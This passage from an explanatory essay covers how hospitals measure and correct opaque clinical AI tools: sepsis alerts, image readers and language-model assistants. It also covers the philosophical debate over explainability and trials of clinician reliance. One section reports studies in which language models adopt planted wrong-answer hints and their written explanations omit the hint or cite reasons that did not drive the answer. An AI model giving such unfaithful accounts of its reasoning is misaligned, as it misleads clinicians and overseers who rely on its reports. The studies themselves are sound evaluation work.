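# Correcting opaque clinical decision-support models without knowing their reasoning

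## What an opaque clinical tool is and what can be measured from outside

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses a score, alert, reading or recommendation about a particular patient. Much of it now runs on models fitted to past patients' data. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that their users cannot learn why two patients got different outputs. Users can still see what went into the model, what came out and, eventually, what happened to the patient. A hospital has to use this information to find and reduce the tool's errors, whether or not clinicians also need reasons for its outputs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) found no consensus among 34 publications on whether they do.

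A sepsis alert is a typical opaque clinical tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The software reads the electronic record and keeps recomputing a risk score for every patient in the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a set level, someone gets an alert.

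An image reader takes a scan and returns a category or a probability. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three neural networks, each more than 82% accurate, that sort brain MRI scans into four grades, from no dementia to moderate dementia.

A language-model assistant answers clinical questions in prose. Its answers depend heavily on the context that the surrounding system supplies. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that this context may include documents from a search, notes from the health record and the patient's own account. Any of these can be wrong. When staff copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next, for example, it ends up looking like confirmed history.

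### Secret models and complicated models

Hildt adopts Jenna Burrell's three reasons a model can be a "black box": deliberate secrecy, the user's lack of technical training, and the complexity of the model itself. Lack of training is an obstacle for most clinicians, but a hospital can hire a statistician. Secrecy and complexity are harder to overcome, and they call for different remedies.

A secret model can be simple. Wong and colleagues studied a sepsis score made by the software company Epic. Its first version was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each of the patient's values by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights from growing too large during fitting. Hildt counts logistic regression among the methods that are explainable by design. A statistician with the weights could say exactly why a patient scored high,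 but users didn't have them because the model was proprietary.

Publishing every number inside the MRI networks, by contrast, would not help a doctor much. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) note in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that such models often contain millions of weighted parameters, and even experts who inspect them cannot in general say why a given input leads to a given output. One can always describe a program's workings completely, though, according to Blackman and Veerapen, but the description may be too long and involved for any human to understand.

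Developers often offer a substitute, a second and simpler model that approximates the first one's behaviour around a particular case and marks the features that seem to matter. When researchers applied one such method to the three MRI networks, the brain regions it marked as relevant only partly overlapped from network to network. The networks may rely on different regions, or the method may be unreliable, and researchers can't tell which from the marked regions alone.

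Disclosing how a model works removes secrecy but doesn't make the model less complex. Secrecy is also easier to overcome from outside, at least when the model has few inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, hid a set of stroke models behind an interface that returned only predictions. A language model sent chosen inputs and wrote formulas to reproduce the results. The formulas accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the hidden models' outputs for the logistic regressions and 94.1% for the neural networks. Each model had 25 inputs, far fewer than a model that reads brain scans. The typical formula had 128 terms, so clinicians can't yet read even a faithful copy of a hidden model.

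### Why a language model's written reasons do not settle the matter

A language-model assistant is also opaque, even though it can write out reasons on request. Those reasons are further output from the same model and do not necessarily describe how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a small example in which researchers could examine the model's internal workings. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a stored rule of thumb (something near 36 plus something near 60) with other arithmetic steps. Its written explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and left out the rule of thumb.

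A model's explanation of its answer to a medical question can omit what changed the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 exam questions and added a hint to each, a line asserting that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong option in 74%, 80% and 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Linzmayer and Elhadad found much the same with GPT-5.4. When the hint was a bare assertion of the wrong answer, the visible response did not mention it 87% of the time, and in 61% of those responses the model had adopted the asserted answer. Models of this kind also produce a longer reasoning trace before the response. In two open models, that trace mentioned the hint far more often than the response did, but the makers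 of the leading commercial models withhold the full trace from customers.

A model's written explanation can also cite findings that made no difference to its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then deleted the concepts from each question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini listed the facial features among its reasons, but its answer changed only when the heart defect was deleted, not when the facial features were. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a cruder failure in a small model, whose written steps still discussed acute mountain sickness after "acute"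 was changed to "chronic" in the question.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. If several findings point to the same diagnosis, deleting any one of them may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used them all. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. Still, a hospital cannot treat the written reasons as a record of the model's computation. In a sample of recent work on models that write out their reasoning, Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 medical papers based central claims on that assumption. The written reasons may well contain a useful lead, but somebody has to check it against the patient.

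### The basic measures, on 10,000 admissions

The usual measures of a tool's performance require only its outputs and the patients' outcomes, not its reasons. For example, a hypothetical hospital might admit 10,000 patients, 400 of whom develop sepsis, and use a sepsis alert with rates close to those Wong and colleagues measured at the University of Michigan.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
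| Alert | 240 | 1,632 | 1,872 |
| No alert | 160 | 7,968 | 8,128 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 240 of 400, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 7,968 of 9,600, or 83%. The nurse who answers the alerts instead notices the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 240 of 1,872, or about 13%. Roughly seven in eight alerts are false, even though the tool correctly classifies 83% of patients without sepsis, because those patients outnumber the septic ones by 24 to 1.

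The positive predictive value therefore depends on how common sepsis is at the hospital as well as on the tool. If 800 of the 10,000 had sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, the tool would give 480 true alerts and 1,564 false ones. The share of correct alerts would rise to 23% without any change to the model.

The alert threshold is the score above which the tool flags a patient. Lowering it catches more sepsis but also flags more patients who do not have it. If a lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 70%, the hospital would catch 60 more septic patients and get 1,248 more false alerts.

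Makers tend to advertise the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 for the same tool and patients as the 13% figure. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such models, therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds wards would use.

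The AUROC measures only how well a tool ranks patients, so halving every patient's score does not change it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If 500 admissions get a predicted risk of 20%, about 100 of them should turn out to have sepsis. If only 50 do, the tool overstates the risk in that range by a factor of two, however well it ranks patients.

This scheme works for image readers once somebody has established the true diagnosis for each scan. It is poorly suited to a language-model assistant because clinicians have to mark its answers right or wrong one by one, and without a score there is no threshold to adjust or calibration to check. The sepsis table may also count some correct alerts as false. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert for a patient whose sepsis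 clinicians missed would be counted among the 1,632 false ones.

### Three levels of access

How much a hospital can do about an error depends on what it can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations of AI failures by the material an investigator can obtain, not by the investigator's job title. Three levels of access matter for correcting a clinical tool.

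**Logged outputs with outcomes.** The hospital has a record of each score and the patient's outcome. This is enough to calculate every measure above and to recalibrate, which means correcting the scores without changing the model. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population*, a study of deaths after heart-valve replacement, describes recalibration using a logistic regression that predicts the true outcome from only the model's predicted probability. The hospital can also change the threshold. If its log includes patient characteristics, it can set a different correction or threshold for one group. But it can learn only from the patients who arrive, and it may take years to see enough patients with rare combinations of conditions.

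With **query access**, the hospital can send the model inputs of its own choosing and read the outputs. It can change only one value in a real patient's record and see whether the score changes, which often shows which input drives an error. It can also test a fix to the data, such as a corrected unit of measurement, on thousands of old records before using it on live ones. This testing is useful because changing the inputs of a model nobody can inspect does not have guaranteed effects, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026) warns about early-warning systems that institutions buy from vendors. The hospital still needs outcome data to check whether the model is right about patients, since queries show only what it computes.

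**The right to retrain or edit.** Only this level changes the model itself. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for infections in dialysis patients, lists two such changes beyond recalibration. Revision re-estimates how much each predictor counts, and extension adds new predictors. *Fairness Theatre* reports that vendors' contracts generally forbid both access to the model and changes to it. But the right to retrain can come without access to the model's internals. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study used a version fine-tuned on their own past patients, and the model remained proprietary.

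Being able to edit a model also doesn't guarantee a clean repair. A second study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), built a small simulated network with 209 weights that underestimated the risk of death for older women farmers because the training records had missed some of their deaths. A language model with query access found the group in all three runs, as it did when given the network's weights. The edits to the weights were meant to raise the group's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of dying) by 1.6 without affecting other patients. They raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average, enough to turn a 20% risk into 17% or 23%. A short script did slightly better but also changed other patients' risks.

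### Correcting an output, a recurring error or the model

"Correcting the AI" can mean any of three things. In the invented hospital, suppose that 40 of the 160 missed patients were on dialysis.

A doctor who examines a dialysis patient, distrusts the low score and starts antibiotics has corrected one output. She can do this without access to the model. But the next dialysis patient will get the same low score, and a different doctor may not correct it.

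If the hospital reviews its log, finds that the model scores dialysis patients too low, and lowers the alert threshold for all of them, it has corrected a recurring error. The model still computes the same scores, but lower scores now trigger alerts for these patients. The hospital can do this without knowing why the scores are low, but it has to identify the group, find enough patients in it to trust the error count, and accept more false alerts among them.

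Correcting the model means changing its computation so that it gives dialysis patients better scores in the first place. The maker can do this, and so can a hospital with the right to retrain the model. The change could also help patients whose shared problem nobody has yet noticed, or harm some of them. The hospital's 60% and 83% come from the old model, so it would have to count again after the change.

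## Can errors be prevented when nobody knows why they happen?

A hospital that lowers its sepsis threshold for dialysis patients is trying to prevent an error whose cause it doesn't know. Philosophers and doctors disagree about how well this approach can work. In 2021 the bioethicist Benjamin Lang replied to a defence of opaque tools, arguing that they may leave medicine unable to prevent their errors from recurring.

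### Trusting a tool because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor may believe an output when it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the steps in between. They call this position computational reliabilism. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff can judge its reliability by comparing its results with known answers and experimental data, testing whether those results are artefacts of its design, reviewing its record in earlier use, and consulting experts.

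Durán and Jongsma don't think an explanation of the program could do this alone. Suppose a second program draws a heatmap over a photograph of a mole to show which parts led a classifier to call it a melanoma. The user now believes she knows what the classifier responded to, but she has no more insight into the heatmap program than she had into the classifier. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as a further sign of reliability, but not a sufficient one.

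Durán and Jongsma also separate believing an output from acting on it. If a reliable tool reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, two doctors who both put safety first may act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma argue that the doctor remains responsible for the choice, just as doctors are responsible for mistakes involving MRI scanners whose workings they couldn't fully explain.

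### Lang's objection

Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, grants nearly all of this, including that opacity alone is no reason to distrust an accurate tool. His complaint is that naming a responsible doctor settles only whom to blame and who should compensate the victim. Medicine also owes victims some assurance that others won't suffer the same fate, and with an opaque tool it may be unable to give one. His argument has four steps:

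1. Medicine reduces errors by finding the underlying factors that made a failure likely and removing them.
2. Finding those factors takes a thorough investigation of the failure, which Lang calls an autopsy.
3. When the failure lies mainly in an opaque model, investigators may be unable to carry out the autopsy.
4. The hospital then can't prevent the same failure, and a tool that is 97% accurate will go on failing an unidentified 3% of patients.

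The 97% figure is an illustration, and Lang puts the conclusion as a question. He acknowledges that many models adjust their weights after mislabelling a case and so might correct the error, but he replies that this could take many more repeats of the same mistake and might never work. The diagnostic models that Hanhart and Zohar (2026) discuss in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* can't correct errors this way, because they stop learning once a regulator has cleared them and so don't improve when doctors overrule them.

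### Does prevention require the mechanism?

Much of Lang's argument depends on the word "unidentified". A 97% accuracy rate doesn't show which patients the errors affect, but a hospital can sometimes find that out without examining the model's inner workings.

Suppose a model misreads 300 of 10,000 chest X-rays. Radiologists recheck the films and find that 150 of the 300 errors came from one portable machine, which produced only 500 of the films. The model is wrong on 30% of the portable films and about 1.6% of the others. Nobody knows why it does worse on the portable films, but the hospital can still send all of them to a radiologist. If she misreads 50 of the 500, total errors fall from 300 to 200, and accuracy rises from 97% to 98%.

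This arguably counts as prevention in Lang's sense, which means remedying factors that contribute to an error or make it more likely. The portable machine is such a factor, even though it lies outside the model. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) give a medical precedent in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, recalling that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy when nobody knew why it worked. Similarly, in a constructed case in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, reviewers trace a missed sepsis to beta-blockers that had slowed the patient's heart, although the vendor won't disclose how the model weighs anything.

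There is also some reason to expect a model's errors to form patterns. According to Hanhart and Zohar, a radiologist's misses come from her own fatigue and blind spots and are largely unrelated from one patient to the next, while a model's misses occur in the groups that its training data underrepresented, in every hospital that runs it. This is dangerous, as they say, because a single flaw can harm the same kind of patient in hundreds of places. But errors that keep affecting the same kind of patient are also easier to find than a tired radiologist's.

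A description of the failing cases won't always be available, though. If the 300 errors were spread evenly across the films, only 15 would be among the portable ones, and sending those films to the same radiologist would add 35 errors. Knowing the mechanism might not help these patients either. If a tumour doesn't show on the film, a transparent model will miss it too, so some of Lang's 3% may come from the limits of the X-ray rather than the model's opacity.

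Counting outcomes can also miss an error. Blackman and Veerapen quote a standard example, a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma did do better, because hospitals gave them intensive care. Comparing predictions with outcomes would have revealed nothing wrong, yet a doctor who used the low risk scores to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered these patients. To catch the problem, someone has to notice that asthma lowers the score and know enough medicine to find that odd. The philosopher Alex John London, whom they also quote, replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under the usual treatment, which is what its data could show. He thinks the mistake is using it to decide who needs treatment.

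Lang's objection is strongest on timing, because a hospital that relies on outcomes learns where a tool fails only after it has failed. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites deep-learning models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Anyone who knew this could predict errors at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently, before they harmed a patient there. Without that knowledge, the hospital would have to test the tool on its own past X-rays beforehand or discover the problem in live use.

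### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

London's wider case for opaque tools, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, rests on a comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though why it works remains uncertain. Evidence of benefit justified both. Relying on a convincing mechanism, however, can do harm. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because in theory removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed the theory to be false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because it may deny patients more accurate ones. He would limit each model to the specific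 tasks it has been tested on.

Grote replies that evidence about a model generalizes less well to new settings than evidence about a drug. Doctors often expect a drug's measured effect to hold outside the trial, but a model's performance can drop sharply at another hospital in the same city because the patients, the cameras or the way staff label the data are different. He mentions a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Pierce and colleagues say that models also differ from drugs because many algorithms change as they take in new data, while aspirin works the same way from year to year. That objection is weaker for models that regulators have frozen.

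The Thai case is better evidence for local testing than for explanation. The trouble was the lighting in the room, which staff could discover and fix without knowing the model's weights. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to perform well in new places. Larger and more varied training data or removing misleading cues might achieve this, but he doubts that either would be enough alone in medicine, where datasets are small and there are too many cues to remove. Blackman and Veerapen add that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, if the maker describes them, and that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. The rejoinder doesn't refute London's standard, but meeting it takes more work because each hospital has to gather some of the evidence again.

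In the same 2023 paper, Hatherley and colleagues point to another weakness in London's argument. An accurate output helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly, and clinicians may ignore a tool they can't interpret. A less accurate tool they understand could then do more good. This may well be true of some tools, and trials that measured patient outcomes could show which.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explainability can never improve accuracy and may reduce it, because explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. This is true of the best possible models, but a hospital chooses among the few it can buy, and the most accurate of those may be explainable.

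### Today's patient and the next one

Pierce and colleagues think the need for explanation differs between current and future patients. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit may follow a tool's recommendation because the tool is more accurate than anything else she has, even if the framework behind it later turns out to be wrong. The tool's accuracy justifies using it across the whole group of patients, but she can't tell from its accuracy which recommendations are mistaken. For future patients, they argue, medicine also has to look for causes, because a model that relies only on associations may fail when circumstances change. For instance, a lung-disease model that relies on the type of X-ray machine may go wrong in a hospital with different machines.

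The explanation Pierce and colleagues want is mostly about disease. Their main example is acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function that often accompanies sepsis. Patients with both conditions may die of the kidney injury, or of the sepsis by some other route. Until researchers know how much each route contributes, nobody can say how many lives a drug that always prevented the kidney injury would save. A doctor couldn't work that out from a prediction model's weights, even with access to all of them. Causal reasoning also needs testing. Dopamine increases urine output, so doctors used to give it to protect the kidneys, until trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

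This distinction supports Lang only in part. Better knowledge of disease should reduce errors in the long run, but research on disease can continue while hospitals use an opaque tool. A hospital that has found the tool's errors on portable X-rays can act on them without waiting for the results of that research.

Pierce and colleagues do insist on transparency about what a tool's terms mean. They cite a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models built to predict it. Most claimed to use the same international definition, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, the most powerful prognostic sign. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured weight, an estimate or an ideal weight for someone of that age and sex. A hospital can't count a tool's errors properly without knowing exactly what the tool predicts. The maker could supply the definition without disclosing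 the model.

### What clinicians could learn from a model's reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, defend transparency on the grounds that it could help clinicians. In one example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her plan. In another case, she might find that the model had made a rare mistake and overrule it. If an opaque model were more accurate than she is, she would be more likely to err by keeping to her own plan, but following the model would mean acting against her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

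In one real example, a model predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest for patients whom doctors had connected to a machine that circulates and oxygenates the blood. The model associated outcomes with creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Researchers then developed a new score, which included creatinine, for deciding who should receive the treatment.

If clinicians do learn in this way, the errors that become less likely are mainly their own. The doctor who now knows about the genetic disposition will treat the next such patient better with or without the software, but when she overrules the model's rare mistake, she corrects only that output.

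Lim and colleagues claim less than their examples might suggest. They count a model as transparent only if people can understand it directly or if a second model closely represents how it works, and they accept that the opaque models worth using may have no such second model. They treat transparency as a reason to prefer a tool, but one that another tool's greater accuracy could outweigh. They also discuss an accurate but useless explanation, in which a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy largely because the patient plays badminton. In response, they say that designers should make the relevance of each reason clear and that hospitals should train doctors to use explanations. They cite an emergency risk score that is both readable and accurate, but leave open whether more complex models can be both.

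### Explanations that only approximate the model

Most of the explanations that accompany opaque models only approximate how those models work. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong, because one that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Boris Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold", rationalisations that satisfy users without improving their understanding. Other researchers found that some explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

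Joshua Hatherley once shared some of these doubts, and the 2023 paper he co-wrote concluded that approximate explanations could not yet overcome the problem of opacity. In 2026, he and different co-authors defended such explanations on more modest grounds. They argue that an explanation can misdescribe a model's inner steps and still help users predict how the output will change when the inputs change, much as idealised models help scientists. Human experts often misdescribe their own reasoning too, and their colleagues rely on them anyway. In one experiment they cite, radiologists who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists who used the opaque tool alone.

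The experimental evidence is mixed, so the two sets of philosophers read it differently. Both cite 2023 work by Mor Vered and colleagues. Lim and colleagues take it as evidence, with qualifications, that explanations reduce over-reliance, while Hatherley and colleagues report that explanations failed to reduce it and sometimes increased it.

Approximate explanations are weakest where Lang most needs help preventing repeated errors. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations may not reliably reveal a model's dependence on an irrelevant cue, such as the position of a patient's shoulders. A comparison in one of their notes suggests why a repair might then fail. A manager rejects an upgrade, citing a shortage of money. The shortage is real, but he is actually worried about what the upgrade would do to his own role, so finding the money wouldn't change his answer. Similarly, an explanation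 might attribute errors to the edges of the X-rays when the model is relying on something else. The hospital could crop every image, count just as many errors afterwards, and then try another suggestion.

### Which errors can a hospital reduce from outside?

The published debate gives little guidance on that question. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers published over six years in 25 journals, and their running tally of papers for and against explainability shows no trend in either direction. They sort the arguments into nine themes, including consent, trust, liability and scientific discovery. None of the themes is preventing a repeat of the same error, although the topic comes up under performance, where one paper suggests that explanations would help people improve the technology. They conclude that the arguments don't make explainability necessary when a clinician takes the decision,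 and they object only to opaque tools that decide alone. This conclusion addresses whether a hospital may use an opaque tool, but not how far the hospital can correct one.

A hospital can test this for any particular tool by looking for a description of the cases in which the tool fails, changing how staff handle those cases, and counting the errors again among new patients. Lang would be right about any remaining errors that knowing the mechanism would have prevented. The result will vary from one error to another. Someone has to establish the correct diagnosis, the records have to contain whatever the failures have in common, and there must be enough failures to distinguish a pattern from chance. The hospital also needs a better option for those patients than following the tool. The portable X-rays met all these conditions. A rare disease that the tool misses and no doctor later diagnoses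 would not even be counted in the 3%.

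## How well clinicians catch the tool's errors

A hospital that sends its portable X-rays to a radiologist relies on her to do better than the tool. Clinical decision support usually leaves the final decision to a clinician, so a wrong output harms a patient only if the clinician acts on it. The clinician can err by following the tool when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

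Clinicians may be more accurate with an opaque tool than without it, even if they can't tell when it is wrong. For example, a doctor who is right seven times in ten would improve by always copying a tool that is right nine times in ten, but she would catch none of its errors.

### Diagnoses with and without the tool

In most experiments, clinicians diagnose more accurately with a tool's help. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language-model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Only one physician did worse. Some of the gain may have come from looking at each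 question twice, since no group did so without CORA.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with scans, either without a language model or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Compared with no advice, a diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a ranked list of five diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, but either gain could have been due to chance. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

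In other studies, the improvement from AI assistance ranges from almost nothing to a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI can improve medical diagnostic accuracy* describes an early experiment in which physicians with ChatGPT-4 had a median score of 76 on a set of cases, compared with 74 for physicians with the usual reference works. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. The physicians put the right condition first 11.5% of the time when working alone, and an image classifier's suggestions raised that by 21.5 points.

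The tool often does better alone than the clinician does with it. ChatGPT-4 alone scored about 92 in the Stanford experiment, and GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), about five percentage points better than the physicians who had just read its answers, so those physicians must have rejected a good deal of correct advice.

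These experiments measured diagnoses, not patient outcomes. A ward trial may find no benefit because the model is poor, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the model may also be good and deliver its advice in an unhelpful way. Conversely, a tool may help a doctor score better on exam questions without changing how she treats her patients, for instance because she would have ordered the decisive test anyway.

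### Right answers rejected and wrong ones accepted

Only the cases where clinicians and the tool disagree show whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. In Chanda's experiment, the physician was initially wrong and CORA right in 171 decisions, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64%). In 48 decisions the physician was initially right and CORA wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%). Someone who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so the physicians were exercising some judgement. But they missed 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up 17 right answers.

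They therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance, mainly because CORA was usually right. This pattern may be common. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which clinicians discarded good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

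Over-reliance is easy to overstate without knowing what clinicians would have decided alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong unaided, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. The pathologists were therefore right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and at least three in ten of those correct diagnoses became wrong with the model's help.

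Some wrong outputs are much harder to resist than others. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer, whether or not they believed the answer. When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because supportive citations were not assigned at random, physicians already inclined to switch may have read the sources more generously. But the gap is wide, and the physicians had no obvious way to know when they should keep their own answer.

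### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested how well clinicians catch a model's errors in a trial published in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without a model's prediction, as a baseline. The next six came with one, sometimes from a sound model and sometimes from one the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, an image marking what the model had relied on, and 231 did not.

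Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%, according to McKnight's Senior Living. The sound model raised it by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, so the explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost.

The explanations helped little even though they were accurate. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this still had to conclude that the prediction was worthless and then make the diagnosis herself. Many may not have considered that the prediction could be worthless, since nearly 67% of the participants did not know a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

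*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for explanations, which philosophers cite in defending them. In the study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. All the radiologists saw a model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap, a gain of 4.7 percentage points.

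Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms on films without lesions. Judging by the averages, these fell from about 14 to 10 of the 43 clear films. The model classified 45 of the 50 films correctly. Applying the reported rates to those 45 right outputs and 5 wrong ones gives the following result for an average radiologist.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
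|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 45 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| Wrong outputs overruled, of 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Films read correctly, of 50 | 35.5 | 39.5 |

In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists with heatmaps followed the model more when it was right, but they overruled 50.8% of its wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. Each radiologist saw only five wrong outputs, so the drop may mean little, but it isn't evidence that heatmaps helped them catch the model's errors. The paper's discussion says that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, and Hatherley and colleagues quote that sentence in defence of heatmaps. It is true only of the other half of the study, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected circuit boards and overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs with heatmaps, compared with 86.4% without.

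The factory workers probably had an easier check. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, so when the heatmap marked a spot, they could compare the two to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a marked patch of lung has no faultless picture of the same patient. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an output take less effort than accepting it.

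Written explanations can persuade people without making the tool's answer easier to check. Xu and colleagues also tested 623 people without medical training on telling melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw twelve photographs, and the classifier was right on ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction, and others saw a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. When the classifier was right, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and the explanation raised it by 13.4. When the classifier was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that the explanations often made people more confident in their wrong answers.

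The physicians in the same study seemed much harder to mislead. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy in any format, and written explanations made their confidence better match whether they were right. Xu and colleagues attribute this resistance to the physicians' expertise, and they found that 320 medical students deferred more on the same task. But the physicians named the right condition only 11.5% of the time, so there were very few correct answers for a wrong prediction to change. Their apparent resilience may be partly a floor effect, and it would be unwise to count on it among doctors who know the subject better.

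### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often each tool was right. For a task with two possible answers, such as lesion or no lesion, the effect of adding an explanation is

change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

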